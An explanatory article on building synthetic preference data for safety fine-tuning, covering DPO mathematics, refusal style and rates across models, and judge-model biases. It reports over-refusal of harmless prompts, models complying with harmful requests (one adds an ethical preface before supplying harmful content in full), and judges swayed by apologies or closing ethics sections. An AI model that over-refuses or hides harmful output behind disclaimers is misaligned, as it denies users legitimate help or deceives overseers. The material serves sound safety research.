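# Synthetic preference data for safety fine-tuning and the mismatch between the models that generate it

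## How preference data for safety is generated

Synthetic preference data is training data in which every prompt comes with two model-written responses and a label for the better one. Developers use it late in a language model's training, partly to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. People used to supply all the labels. *SpecAlign* (2026), a paper on automated safety data, describes a shift towards model-generated labels and entire datasets, because newer training methods need more preference data than people can readily provide. The responses often come from models other than the one being trained, and the two responses in a pair can come from quite different models. These models differ in how they phrase responses and which requests they refuse. A model trained on their pairs can pick up these traits along with the safety behaviour, or instead of it.

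### Refusals, harmlessness and the preference pair

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, after which it can continue a recipe for poison about as well as a recipe for soup. Safety fine-tuning is later training that changes how the model responds to harmful requests, usually so that it refuses them. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) defines a refusal as any response without substantial material that helps with the unsafe request, even if the response begins with "Sure". A response that apologises and then gives the instructions counts as fulfilment.

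Harmlessness is broader than refusal. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) judge a question and its answer together and call the pair harmless if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. An answer that steers a troubling question somewhere safe can therefore count as harmless without being a refusal. They define helpfulness separately, so accurate, step-by-step instructions for making methamphetamine are both helpful and extremely harmful. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, often because it looks like a harmful one.

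The simplest way to teach a model safe behavior is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate given responses by raising the probability of each response after its prompt. SFT provides only examples to copy, whereas a preference pair contains a chosen response to favor and a rejected one to avoid. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes the usual arrangement in safety training, where the rejected response can contain harmful content and the chosen one appropriately refuses to provide it.

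In an invented example, the prompt is "How can I read my flatmate's messages without her noticing?" The chosen response might be "I can't help with reading someone's messages behind her back. If something between you is worrying you, it may be better to raise it with her." The rejected response might be "Wait until she leaves her phone unlocked, then link her account to your laptop." One response refuses and the other complies, which is the difference the developer wants the model to learn. But the chosen response also opens with "I can't", is longer, and talks about feelings. The training procedure has no way to separate these incidental differences from the intended one.

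### What DPO rewards

The older way to use such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), goes through a reward model, a separate model that learns from the pairs to give any response a score. The target model, meaning the one in training, then learns by trial and error to write responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to leave the separate reward model out. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the target on the pairs themselves. It scores any response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by

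$$R(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and adjusts the target to make the following loss, averaged over all the pairs in the dataset, as small as possible:

$$\mathrm{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(R(y_w) - R(y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response ("win") and $y_l$ is the rejected one ("lose"). $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the target, with its current parameters $\theta$, assigns to the whole response $y$ given the prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the target from before preference training. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A smaller constant $\beta$ lets the target move further from the reference model.

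The score $R(y)$ is the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the target's probability of $y$ to the reference model's. It is positive when the target is more likely than the reference model to give the response, and negative when it is less likely. The formula comes from the RLHF objective. For any reward $r$, the best policy under the drift penalty is the reference model's distribution multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled to sum to one. Solving for $r$ gives the implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we subtract the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's.

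At the start of training, the target and reference models are identical, both implicit rewards are zero, and the loss on every pair is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response while halving that of the rejected one. The rewards become about +0.07 and −0.07, and the loss falls only to 0.63. Bringing it near zero takes a far larger shift. But the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words), so small changes to every token in a long response add up quickly. A consistent difference in style lets training make such changes. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less probable, as Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) document in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

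Nothing in the loss refers to safety. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out what it does favour. They treat the chosen responses as draws from one distribution, $\pi_w$, and the rejected ones as independent draws from another, $\pi_l$. The policy that minimizes the loss is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

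Training favors a response to the extent that it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, whatever the reason. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, the exponent is 10, so the probability of a response twice as common on the chosen side is multiplied by just over a thousand before rescaling. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, but they move towards it. If every refusal in a dataset opened with "I understand your concern" and no rejected response did, training would reinforce that opening as much as the refusal.

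### Who writes and who labels

To make a preference pair, a generator writes the responses and a labeller decides which one is chosen. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of the two, which much of the earlier work had combined. The labeller can be a person, a reward model, a judge model (a general language model instructed to grade) or a rule. Researchers can also change the labels in an existing dataset without changing the responses. SafeDPO, a method summarized in *BSO* (2026), does this by swapping the labels in each pair where the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe.

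In HH-RLHF, one of the best-known preference datasets, models wrote the responses and people judged them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models, nearly all of which had 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. For the harmlessness data, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so safety training uses the other response as the chosen one. The core of the harmlessness data is 42,000 comparisons, all with text from a single model. The human judgments were not very consistent, with crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreeing around 63% of the time on a sample of about 320 comparisons.

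*Constitutional AI* (2022) then used a model to produce the harmlessness labels as well. People wrote the principles for the labelling model and continued to label helpfulness themselves.

BeaverTails went back to human labels. Ji and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from one small model, Alpaca-7B, with settings that made the sampling more random. More than 70 crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe, then ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, with every safe answer above every unsafe one in the harmlessness ranking. In the larger release, the crowdworkers agreed on the safe-or-unsafe mark 82% of the time but on the harmlessness ranking only 61% of the time, apparently because it is harder to decide which of two bad answers is worse.

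The same university later released a sibling dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024). Three Alpaca models of 7 to 8 billion parameters wrote the responses, and annotators working jointly with AI labeled them, producing 166,800 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote many of the prompts. Wang and colleagues say it also wrote responses, but the dataset's own paper lists only the three Alpaca models as response writers.

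*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used models both to write responses and to grade them. For each of about 64,000 prompts, it drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 was also in the pool of 17. None of the four scores measures harmlessness, so the dataset is better suited to general training than to safety training. Researchers have nevertheless adopted its method for safety data, sampling responses from many models and having another model grade them.

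### Four ways to build a pair

Wang and colleagues compare several recipes for safety data. Most are versions of four constructions.

In self-generated data, the target model writes several responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response is labeled chosen and the lowest-scoring one rejected. The data contains no other model's text, but the reward model's scores determine which responses are used.

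Another method pairs a response from the target model with one from a stronger model, either GPT-4o or an open model several times the target's size. It always labels the stronger model's response as chosen and the target's as rejected, without checking what either one says. If the target correctly refuses a request and the stronger model complies, training on the pair teaches the target to comply. One variant adds a reward model to catch such cases.

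A pool collects responses from several models, and a judge or reward model chooses among them, as in UltraFeedback. For safety prompts, Wang and colleagues built one pool from six models of similar size, including the target model, and a second from eleven models by adding GPT-4o and four larger open models. Any model in a pool can supply the preferred or the rejected response in a pair.

Finally, in a fixed pair, one model writes every chosen response and another, usually smaller, model writes every rejected one. In Intel's orca_dpo_pairs dataset, for example, GPT-4 wrote the chosen responses and LLaMA-13B wrote the rejected ones. The target model doesn't need to write any responses, so a developer can generate the data once and train any number of models on it.

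Wang and colleagues found that how a developer constructs the preference data affects how safe the trained model is. Two differences between distributions help explain why. They are easy to confuse in discussions of "off-policy" data, meaning data that the target model did not write.

### The gap within the pair and the gap to the target

The gap within a preference pair is the difference between the distributions that the chosen and rejected responses come from, which Pan and colleagues write as $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. Some of the gap is necessary because it is what the model is meant to learn. The rest is incidental, such as differences in length, layout or habitual opening phrases. Wang and colleagues measure the gap by training a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. The more accurate the classifier, the wider the gap, but accuracy alone does not show how much of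 the gap concerns safety.

The gap to the target is the difference between the training responses and what the target model would write. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a given model, gives a rough estimate of this gap. A low value means that the model could well have written the text.

In DPO as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, the reference model generates both responses and people label them, so there is initially no mismatch between the sources of the two responses or between those sources and the target model. But Rafailov and colleagues expected practitioners to reuse public datasets, and where the model that generated a dataset is unavailable, they advise fine-tuning on the chosen responses first. This brings the target model closer to the chosen responses but doesn't reduce any mismatch between the chosen and rejected ones.

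| Construction | Writer of chosen / rejected | Labeller | Gap within the pair | Gap to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated | target / target | reward model | only what the ranking selects | almost none at the start |
| Stronger over self | stronger model / target | rule | wide | on the chosen side only |
| Pool | any / any | judge or reward model | narrow if each model wins and loses about equally often | on most responses |
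| Fixed pair | larger / smaller model | rule | wide | depends on how closely the target resembles the two writers |

The gap to the target model and the gap within a pair can each occur without the other. When Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on BeaverTails, the data was the target's own. If a developer trains a Qwen or Mistral model on the same pairs, every response has a gap to the target, but the gap within the pair is unchanged because both responses still come from Alpaca-7B. A well-mixed pool of models is in a similar position. Cui and colleagues deliberately included models of several sizes from the same family in their pool, so that the same writing style would appear at several levels of quality and no style would come to stand for "good". This depends on the labeller, because if it nearly always prefers the same two or three models, the pool becomes close to a fixed pair.

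The reverse case would arise if a developer had already fine-tuned the target model on plenty of text from both the large and the small model that generated a fixed pair of responses. Neither response would then be very improbable under the target, but the two would still differ in all the ways a large model's output differs from a small one's.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant of self-generation in which the target model, after SFT, writes the chosen refusal in each safety pair because its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation) tells it to refuse. The developers had also tried human-written refusals but dropped them, partly because they had high perplexity for the model. The mismatch between the model's own refusals and its usual output is small but not zero, since the model would refuse less often without the instruction.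 There is still a mismatch between the two responses in each pair, because the chosen one refuses and the rejected one generally does not.

Self-generated data loses some of its advantage during training, because the target model changes while the stored responses stay the same. A reward model that scores long answers higher will also make the chosen responses longer than the rejected ones, even when one model wrote both.

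### Test sets and what they count

The usual safety measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer. Lower is safer. Some studies report the refusal rate on harmful prompts instead. Five test sets recur in work on the subject:

- AdvBench has 520 harmful requests that a language model wrote. It is repetitive: Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 that ask for instructions to make a bomb.
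- HarmBench covers subjects from cybercrime to chemical and biological harm, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) singles out its requests set in a realistic context as especially important. *HarmBench* (2024) launched it with tests of 18 attack methods and 33 models.
- StrongREJECT has 313 forbidden prompts. A refusal scores zero, and any other response scores between 0 and 1 according to how specific and convincing it is.
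- SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories, and sorts responses into refusal and fulfilment.
- XSTest measures over-refusal with safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to blow up a balloon.

The scorer matters as much as the prompts. Souly and colleagues compared automatic scorers with human ratings of 1,361 responses, mostly to prompts reworded to get around safety training. Searching for stock refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on a 0-to-1 scale, because many responses contained neither a refusal nor useful information. HarmBench's classifier was off by 0.01 on average. Attack success rates from different scorers may therefore not be comparable.

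A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first four sets, so XSTest is run alongside them. *XSTest* (2023) found substantial over-refusal in several leading models of the time and traced it to what it calls lexical overfitting: the models had learned to be overly sensitive to words associated with dangerous requests, even when the request was safe.

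## How models differ in style and in what they refuse

Responses from different language models are easy to tell apart, even though the models share an architecture and much of their training text. The models also often differ in whether they answer harmful requests.

### Recognizing a model by its writing

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a response. They gave the same general-purpose prompts to five chat models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 responses from each, keeping 1,000 for testing. The classifier picked the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It scored 96.3% on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

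Much of what distinguishes one model's writing from another's is word choice. A classifier could still identify the chat model 88.9% of the time after punctuation and formatting were removed and the remaining words were shuffled. GPT-4o favored "certainly" and "overall", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored "based on" and "according to". Models also differ in layout. Accuracy was 73.1% when placeholders replaced all the text and only the headings, lists and bold type were kept.

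Paraphrasing removes little of the difference between models. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini reword every response, then retrained the classifier on the new text, and it reached 91.4% accuracy. Translating the responses into Chinese gave 91.8%. Only summarizing each response in a single paragraph lowered accuracy substantially, to 58.1%, which is still nearly three times chance. So the models also differ in what they include, and having a third model rewrite both responses in a pair is unlikely to remove the difference between them.

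Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. The classifier was right 83.4% of the time when given a response from either the 7-billion or the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, compared with at least 96% for any two of the open models from different developers. A fixed pair of models from one family therefore has a smaller stylistic gap than a pair from two families, but the gap is still wide. When only the sampling settings of a single model changed, the classifier could barely distinguish the responses, with an accuracy of at most 59.6% where chance is 50%. Self-generated data is similar before a reward model starts selecting responses.

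### How models word a refusal

Sun and colleagues used ordinary prompts, so their figures describe style in general. The best evidence on refusals comes from *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 model set-ups. Four models count twice because they ran both with and without extended reasoning. GPT-5.5 classified the responses using a scheme based on linguistic research into how people refuse.

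The older models in the study have a stock refusal. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and 72% of those unexplained refusals were the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Llama 3.1 8B uses "I can't fulfill that request." Later models usually explain what is wrong with the request and often offer a safer alternative.

| Model | No reason given | Apology | Calls the request wrong | Supplies an alternative |
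|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 94% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 40% | 55% | 66% |
| GPT-5.3 | 9% | 4% | 61% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 40% | 88% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 1% | 82% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 4% | 91% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 0% | 11% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 61% | 72% | 45% |

These figures from Li and colleagues are shares of each model's refusals with extended reasoning turned off. The last column is the least reliable, because GPT-5.5 matched the human labels only 83% of the time on alternatives, versus 97% on apologies.

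Most refusals are explicit: the model says outright that it won't do what the user asked. About 10% are implicit, which leaves the user to infer the refusal. For example, a response may warn against bypassing a machine's safety cut-out without ever saying "I can't". Among the Qwen3 models, 22% to 34% of refusals were implicit. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned its role or its nature as an AI in 68% of refusals, while no other model did so in more than 10%.

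Model size has no consistent effect on how refusals are worded. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B word theirs in nearly the same way, but Qwen3-8B apologized in 14% of its refusals and Qwen3-32B in 61%. If a developer built a fixed pair from those two Qwen models and always used the larger one for the chosen response, the apologies would appear mostly in the chosen responses, and DPO would reinforce them.

The provider's safety filters blocked 9.5% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the same share of requests to Grok 4.20, leaving no refusal text for those prompts. Anyone collecting refusals from these models through the same service would therefore have gaps in the data, probably on the most dangerous prompts.

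### What models refuse

Excluding blocked requests, refusal rates on the 200 prompts ranged from 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 92% for Llama 3.1 8B. Every model refused violent crime prompts at least 85% of the time, but the models differed more on defamation, which Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 17% of the time, GPT-4o 42% and GPT-5 92%. There were only 13 defamation prompts, so each one changes a model's rate by about eight points, but a spread that wide is unlikely to be noise.

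*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested the same models on harmful and harmless prompts, all newly generated. It based the harmful prompts on documented AI incidents and the harmless ones on Wikipedia material close to a sensitive subject. Model judges scored the responses.

| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 67.8% |
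| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5 | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| Claude 4.5 | 93.2% | 96.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.9% | 97.7% |
| Grok 4 | 68.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 55.5% | 100.0% |

Models that refuse more harmful requests generally also refuse more harmless ones. Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 do well on both kinds of request, so the trade-off is not fixed. Most of these differences don't show up in older tests. Seven of the eight models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-4o, scored 93% or more on a leaderboard that averages existing safety benchmarks. A developer who picked a generator from that leaderboard would have had little warning that it might comply with a third or more of new harmful prompts.

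The larger model in a family is also not always the safer one. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of harmful prompts handled safely fell from 93.8% at 1 billion parameters to 85.5% at 27 billion. Deniz and colleagues also read responses to a separate set of attacks and found the larger model adding an ethical preface before supplying the harmful content in full. A rule that always labels the larger model's response as chosen would reward such responses.

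In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for disagreement between models on less clear-cut requests. They drew pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had models write requests in which the two values conflict, such as a request for a thrilling story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it), which the researchers used to score all twelve responses. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever value gave the larger figure.

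Of 300,000 requests, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced it across most of the twelve models. The researchers designed the requests to be divisive, so these proportions are a poor guide to everyday use, but they show how much models can differ where no obvious rule applies. On the divisive requests, OpenAI's o3 gave flat refusals far more often than the others. The Claude models tended to refuse more softly and explain why, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied less than 10% of the time.

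OpenAI's models differ even though they are trained to follow the same published specification. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues had 26,295 requests on which the five OpenAI models' responses diverged. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, all five models declined to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The model judges rated all the responses as compliant with the specification.

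Two models from one developer can also differ for reasons outside the models. Claude 4 Opus refused to write a study plan for synthetic biology, while Claude 4 Sonnet was willing to. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a separate classifier that screened Opus's conversations for biological risks. If a developer treats such refusals as the generator's own judgment and trains on them, the target model learns to imitate the filter's mistakes.

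### Changes from one release to the next

Models in the same family can behave differently from one version to the next, so "a GPT model" or "a Claude model" is too vague to describe a generator. Deniz and colleagues found that the two families changed in opposite directions. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, safe handling of harmful prompts rose by 29 percentage points, and the share of harmless prompts answered fell by 3. From Claude 3.5 to Claude 4.5, safe handling fell by 6 points, and the share of harmless prompts answered rose by 29.

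Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, compared the same generations on 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images, and had people rate the responses. Flat refusals became much less common in both families. The Claude results point the same way as Deniz and colleagues': attack success rose from under 3% to about 20%. The GPT results do not. Attack success rose from about 5% for GPT-4o to about 27% for GPT-5, which would make the newer model the less safe one. (The paper's summary puts the increases at only 10 points for Claude and 8 for GPT, but its rates for the individual models imply roughly 17 and 21.)

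The two studies used different prompts, which may be enough to explain the conflict. They also scored responses differently. Deniz and colleagues' judge sorted responses into safe and unsafe, whereas Ford and colleagues used a five-point scale and counted an attack as successful if the response contained any harmful content. A cautious partial answer could therefore count as safe in the first study and as a successful attack in the second, and GPT-5 gives many such answers because of how OpenAI trained it.

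### Safe-completion training

OpenAI's earlier models, including o3, learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer it fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this can go wrong. When a request for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance was phrased as a technical problem, o3 answered it fully. It refused when a request for the same information began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

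Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades what the response contains. In the supervised stage, one of two, a reasoning model receives a prompt and OpenAI's written policy for that type of harm, then writes its reasoning and an answer. The answer can be direct, high-level without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. A judge model discards unsafe answers. The target model trains on the rest, with the policy text removed from the prompt, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

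The second stage is reinforcement learning, where each response earns the reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here $s$ is a safety score from 0 (a severe violation of the policy) to 1 (full compliance), and $h$ is a helpfulness score, also from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's underlying needs in another way, such as a well-explained refusal with a useful alternative.

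Some invented scores illustrate the effect on a dangerous request. Full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 1 for safety but 0.1 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0.1. A response that withholds the dangerous details, explains why and suggests a lawful way to reach the same goal might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0.6. Training on this reward moves the model away from both full answers and flat refusals. When asked the technical version of the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 declined to give figures, referred the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

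GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides safety training, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in that respect, one to refuse and the other to use safe completion. Both followed a recipe similar to that of OpenAI's o4-mini, and they shared the same architecture, other training data and amount of safety training. The researchers tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four responses to each. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use (where the user's intent was unclear). It also marked every response as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

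The safe-completion model was safer than the refusal-trained model on dual-use prompts. The two were about equally safe on benign and malicious prompts, except that the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with illegal acts. Its helpfulness score was slightly higher on benign and dual-use prompts and more than one point higher on malicious ones. Its unsafe outputs were usually less harmful than those of the refusal-trained model.

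Part of the helpfulness gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal a 1 and general safety advice a 2. The human evaluation is better evidence. For each of 2,000 prompts about illegal behavior, three to five reviewers compared the two models' responses, judging safety for themselves instead of by OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They also found the safe-completion model's responses more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. OpenAI ran the whole study on its own models, but its account fits the refusals that Li and colleagues recorded, in which GPT-4o offered an alternative 7% of the time and GPT-5 did so 66% of the time.

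### What a dataset inherits from its generator

A model that trains on another model's responses takes on much of their style. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on responses from Llama 3.1 8B and another on responses from Gemma 2 9B. A classifier could then tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. They also trained base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, which reduced a classifier's accuracy at telling those two apart from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above chance.

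Synthetic data also reproduces the generator's decisions about what to refuse, unless someone filters them out. According to Deniz and colleagues' figures, a developer who collected responses from Claude 3.5 would get refusals to about a third of harmless borderline prompts. Gemini 3 would refuse almost none of these prompts, but close to half of its responses to harmful prompts would be unsafe. A labeller can catch both kinds of error but is less likely to flag a refusal's wording, since a stock refusal and a thoughtful one are both correct responses to a harmful prompt.

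The wording of safety responses affects over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) used one model, Llama 3.3 70B, to edit the responses in 256 safety examples into several versions. One opened with a standard refusal sentence and then explained what was wrong with the request, another kept only the explanation, and a third kept only the refusal sentence. They mixed each version with the same 1,024 general examples and fine-tuned base models on each mixture.

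With both the refusal sentence and the explanation, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 39% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 71% with the explanation alone. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 49% and 75%. Safety suffered slightly with the explanation alone, as compliance on one set of harmful prompts rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. Moving the refusal sentence to the end of the response raised the share of safe prompts Llama answered from 39% to 60%. Kim and Kim conclude that a fixed opening teaches the model to associate refusal with surface features of the prompt, such as the words "blow up", instead of with what the user wants.

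Training on refusal sentences with no explanation, which are what GPT-4o mostly writes, gave poor results on both safe prompts and safety benchmarks. Llama answered 48% of the safe prompts after this training, and its average failure rate on four harder safety benchmarks was 25%, compared with 20% after training on explanations alone. For Mistral, the failure rates were 27% and 15%. Explanations that named the specific act also left the models more willing to answer safe prompts than ones that referred to "this kind of behavior". Because GPT-4o and newer generators write different kinds of refusals, training on their data can produce quite different models, even if the generators refuse exactly the same requests.

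Kim and Kim used supervised fine-tuning, but in preference data the effect also depends on whether the wording appears in the chosen or the rejected response. Suppose a developer takes chosen responses from GPT-5.3 and rejected ones from GPT-4o, and both models refuse a given prompt. The rejected refusal will nearly always contain an apology and the chosen one hardly ever will, so DPO will lower the probability of "I'm sorry". If the target model normally begins its own refusals that way, training on these pairs of refusals could make it less likely to refuse.

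## How preference labels depend on the model that gives them

A labeller can introduce a difference in tone even when one model writes both responses. If two refusals are equally safe and the labeller picks the apologetic one, the target model learns to apologize. The clearest way to measure a labeller's influence is to keep the responses the same and change only the labeller.

### How people and models rate refusals

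*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compares human and model judgments of 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and compare two models' answers. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged the same pairs. A classifier with 88% accuracy identified ethical refusals, which decline on moral, legal or safety grounds, and technical refusals, which cite a missing ability or missing data.

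| Judge | Ethical refusal wins | Ethical refusal loses | Tie | Technical refusal wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8% | 51% | 41% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 27% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 24% |

Part of the gap arises because users declare ties far more often than the models do, but a gap remains after Pasch adjusts for length and the type of the opposing response. An ethical refusal was 27 percentage points more likely to lose than an ordinary answer when users judged, 16 points when Llama judged and 6 points when GPT-4o judged. GPT-4o was not similarly lenient towards technical refusals, so a greater tolerance of unhelpful answers does not alone explain the result.

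Users wrote the prompts and presumably wanted answers, so their votes measure satisfaction more than safety. Still, a developer who had GPT-4o label these pairs would get more pairs with a refusal marked as the preferred response than one who used the human votes. Those extra refusals are usually what the developer wants on harmful prompts, but on harmless prompts they teach the fine-tuned model to over-refuse.

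### Apologies, length and order

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) compared models' safety labels with those of trained annotators. The annotators chose the safer response in each of 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. Eleven judge models from five families did the same task and agreed with the annotators between 62% and 71% of the time.

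To find out what influenced the judges, the researchers paired each response with a copy that differed in one superficial way. Some copies opened with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this", followed by the full original response. Others restated the response at greater length. A reliable judge would call every such pair a tie. In a more realistic test, the researchers compared responses from two different models, added the apology to all of one model's responses and measured how much its win rate changed.

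| Judge | Apology, same response | Longer wording, same response | Apology, different models | Order, different models | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | −25 | +15 | −4 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | +83 | −14 | +13 | −15 | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | −12 | +10 | −29 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +8 | +6 | +18 | 71% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | −5 | +4 | −16 | 70% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 0 | +1 | +13 | 62% |
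| Command R | −49 | +8 | −8 | 0 | 62% |

The first two columns of scores give the altered copy's wins minus its losses, in percentage points. The next two give the shift in win rate. A positive figure for order means the judge favors whichever response comes first.

GPT-4 Turbo nearly always rated a response as safer if it began with an apology, even though the rest of the text was identical. Command R tended to prefer the response without the apology. The effect is much smaller when the responses differ in more than the apology, but at 15 points it is still large enough to change which of two models looks safer. A model's agreement with human annotators is a poor guide to whether it has this bias. Llama 3 70B agreed with the annotators most often but was strongly biased towards apologies, while Command R Plus agreed least often and was barely affected by them.

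In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's realistic test, longer wording moved win rates by no more than about two points, a smaller effect than earlier work would suggest. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the 2023 paper that popularized model judges, had warned that they can be biased towards longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant kept the meaning fixed, whereas earlier tests had lengthened answers in ways that could also change their quality.

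Judges also make mistakes on responses that mix caution with compliance. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a model that answered a Telugu prompt with step-by-step advice on running an unauthorized deepfake advertising campaign. The judge accepted the response because it ended with a short section on ethics. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge, human reviewers checked 500 responses that a small judge model had labeled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a substantive answer.

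Models disagree far less about whether a response is a plain refusal. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) used three judges from different developers to score translations and summaries. Their agreement on whether a model had refused was about 0.98, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their agreement on whether it had added a warning was 0.75 to 0.80. The choice of labeller therefore matters most when a response is partly cautious or when both responses refuse.

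### What DPO learns from a preference for apologies

Suppose a user asks how to forge a doctor's signature on a prescription, and the target model writes two refusals. One is "I'm sorry, but I can't help you forge a prescription. A pharmacist can explain how to get a repeat." The other is the same without "I'm sorry, but". The two are equally safe, so a good judge would label the pair a tie and the developer would drop it. But a judge biased toward apologies might choose the apologetic version in nine out of ten such pairs.

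Let $d$ be the implicit reward of the apologetic refusal minus that of the plain one. The average DPO loss on these pairs is

$$-0.9\log\sigma(d) - 0.1\log\sigma(-d)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(d) = 0.9$, which makes $d$ the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. Since $\beta$ is again 0.1, the log-odds of apologizing would have to rise by $d/\beta$, or about 22, which multiplies the odds by about 3.5 billion. Training stops long before then, but even a tenth of that rise in log-odds multiplies the odds by 9. A model that apologized in half of these refusals would then apologize in 90% of them.

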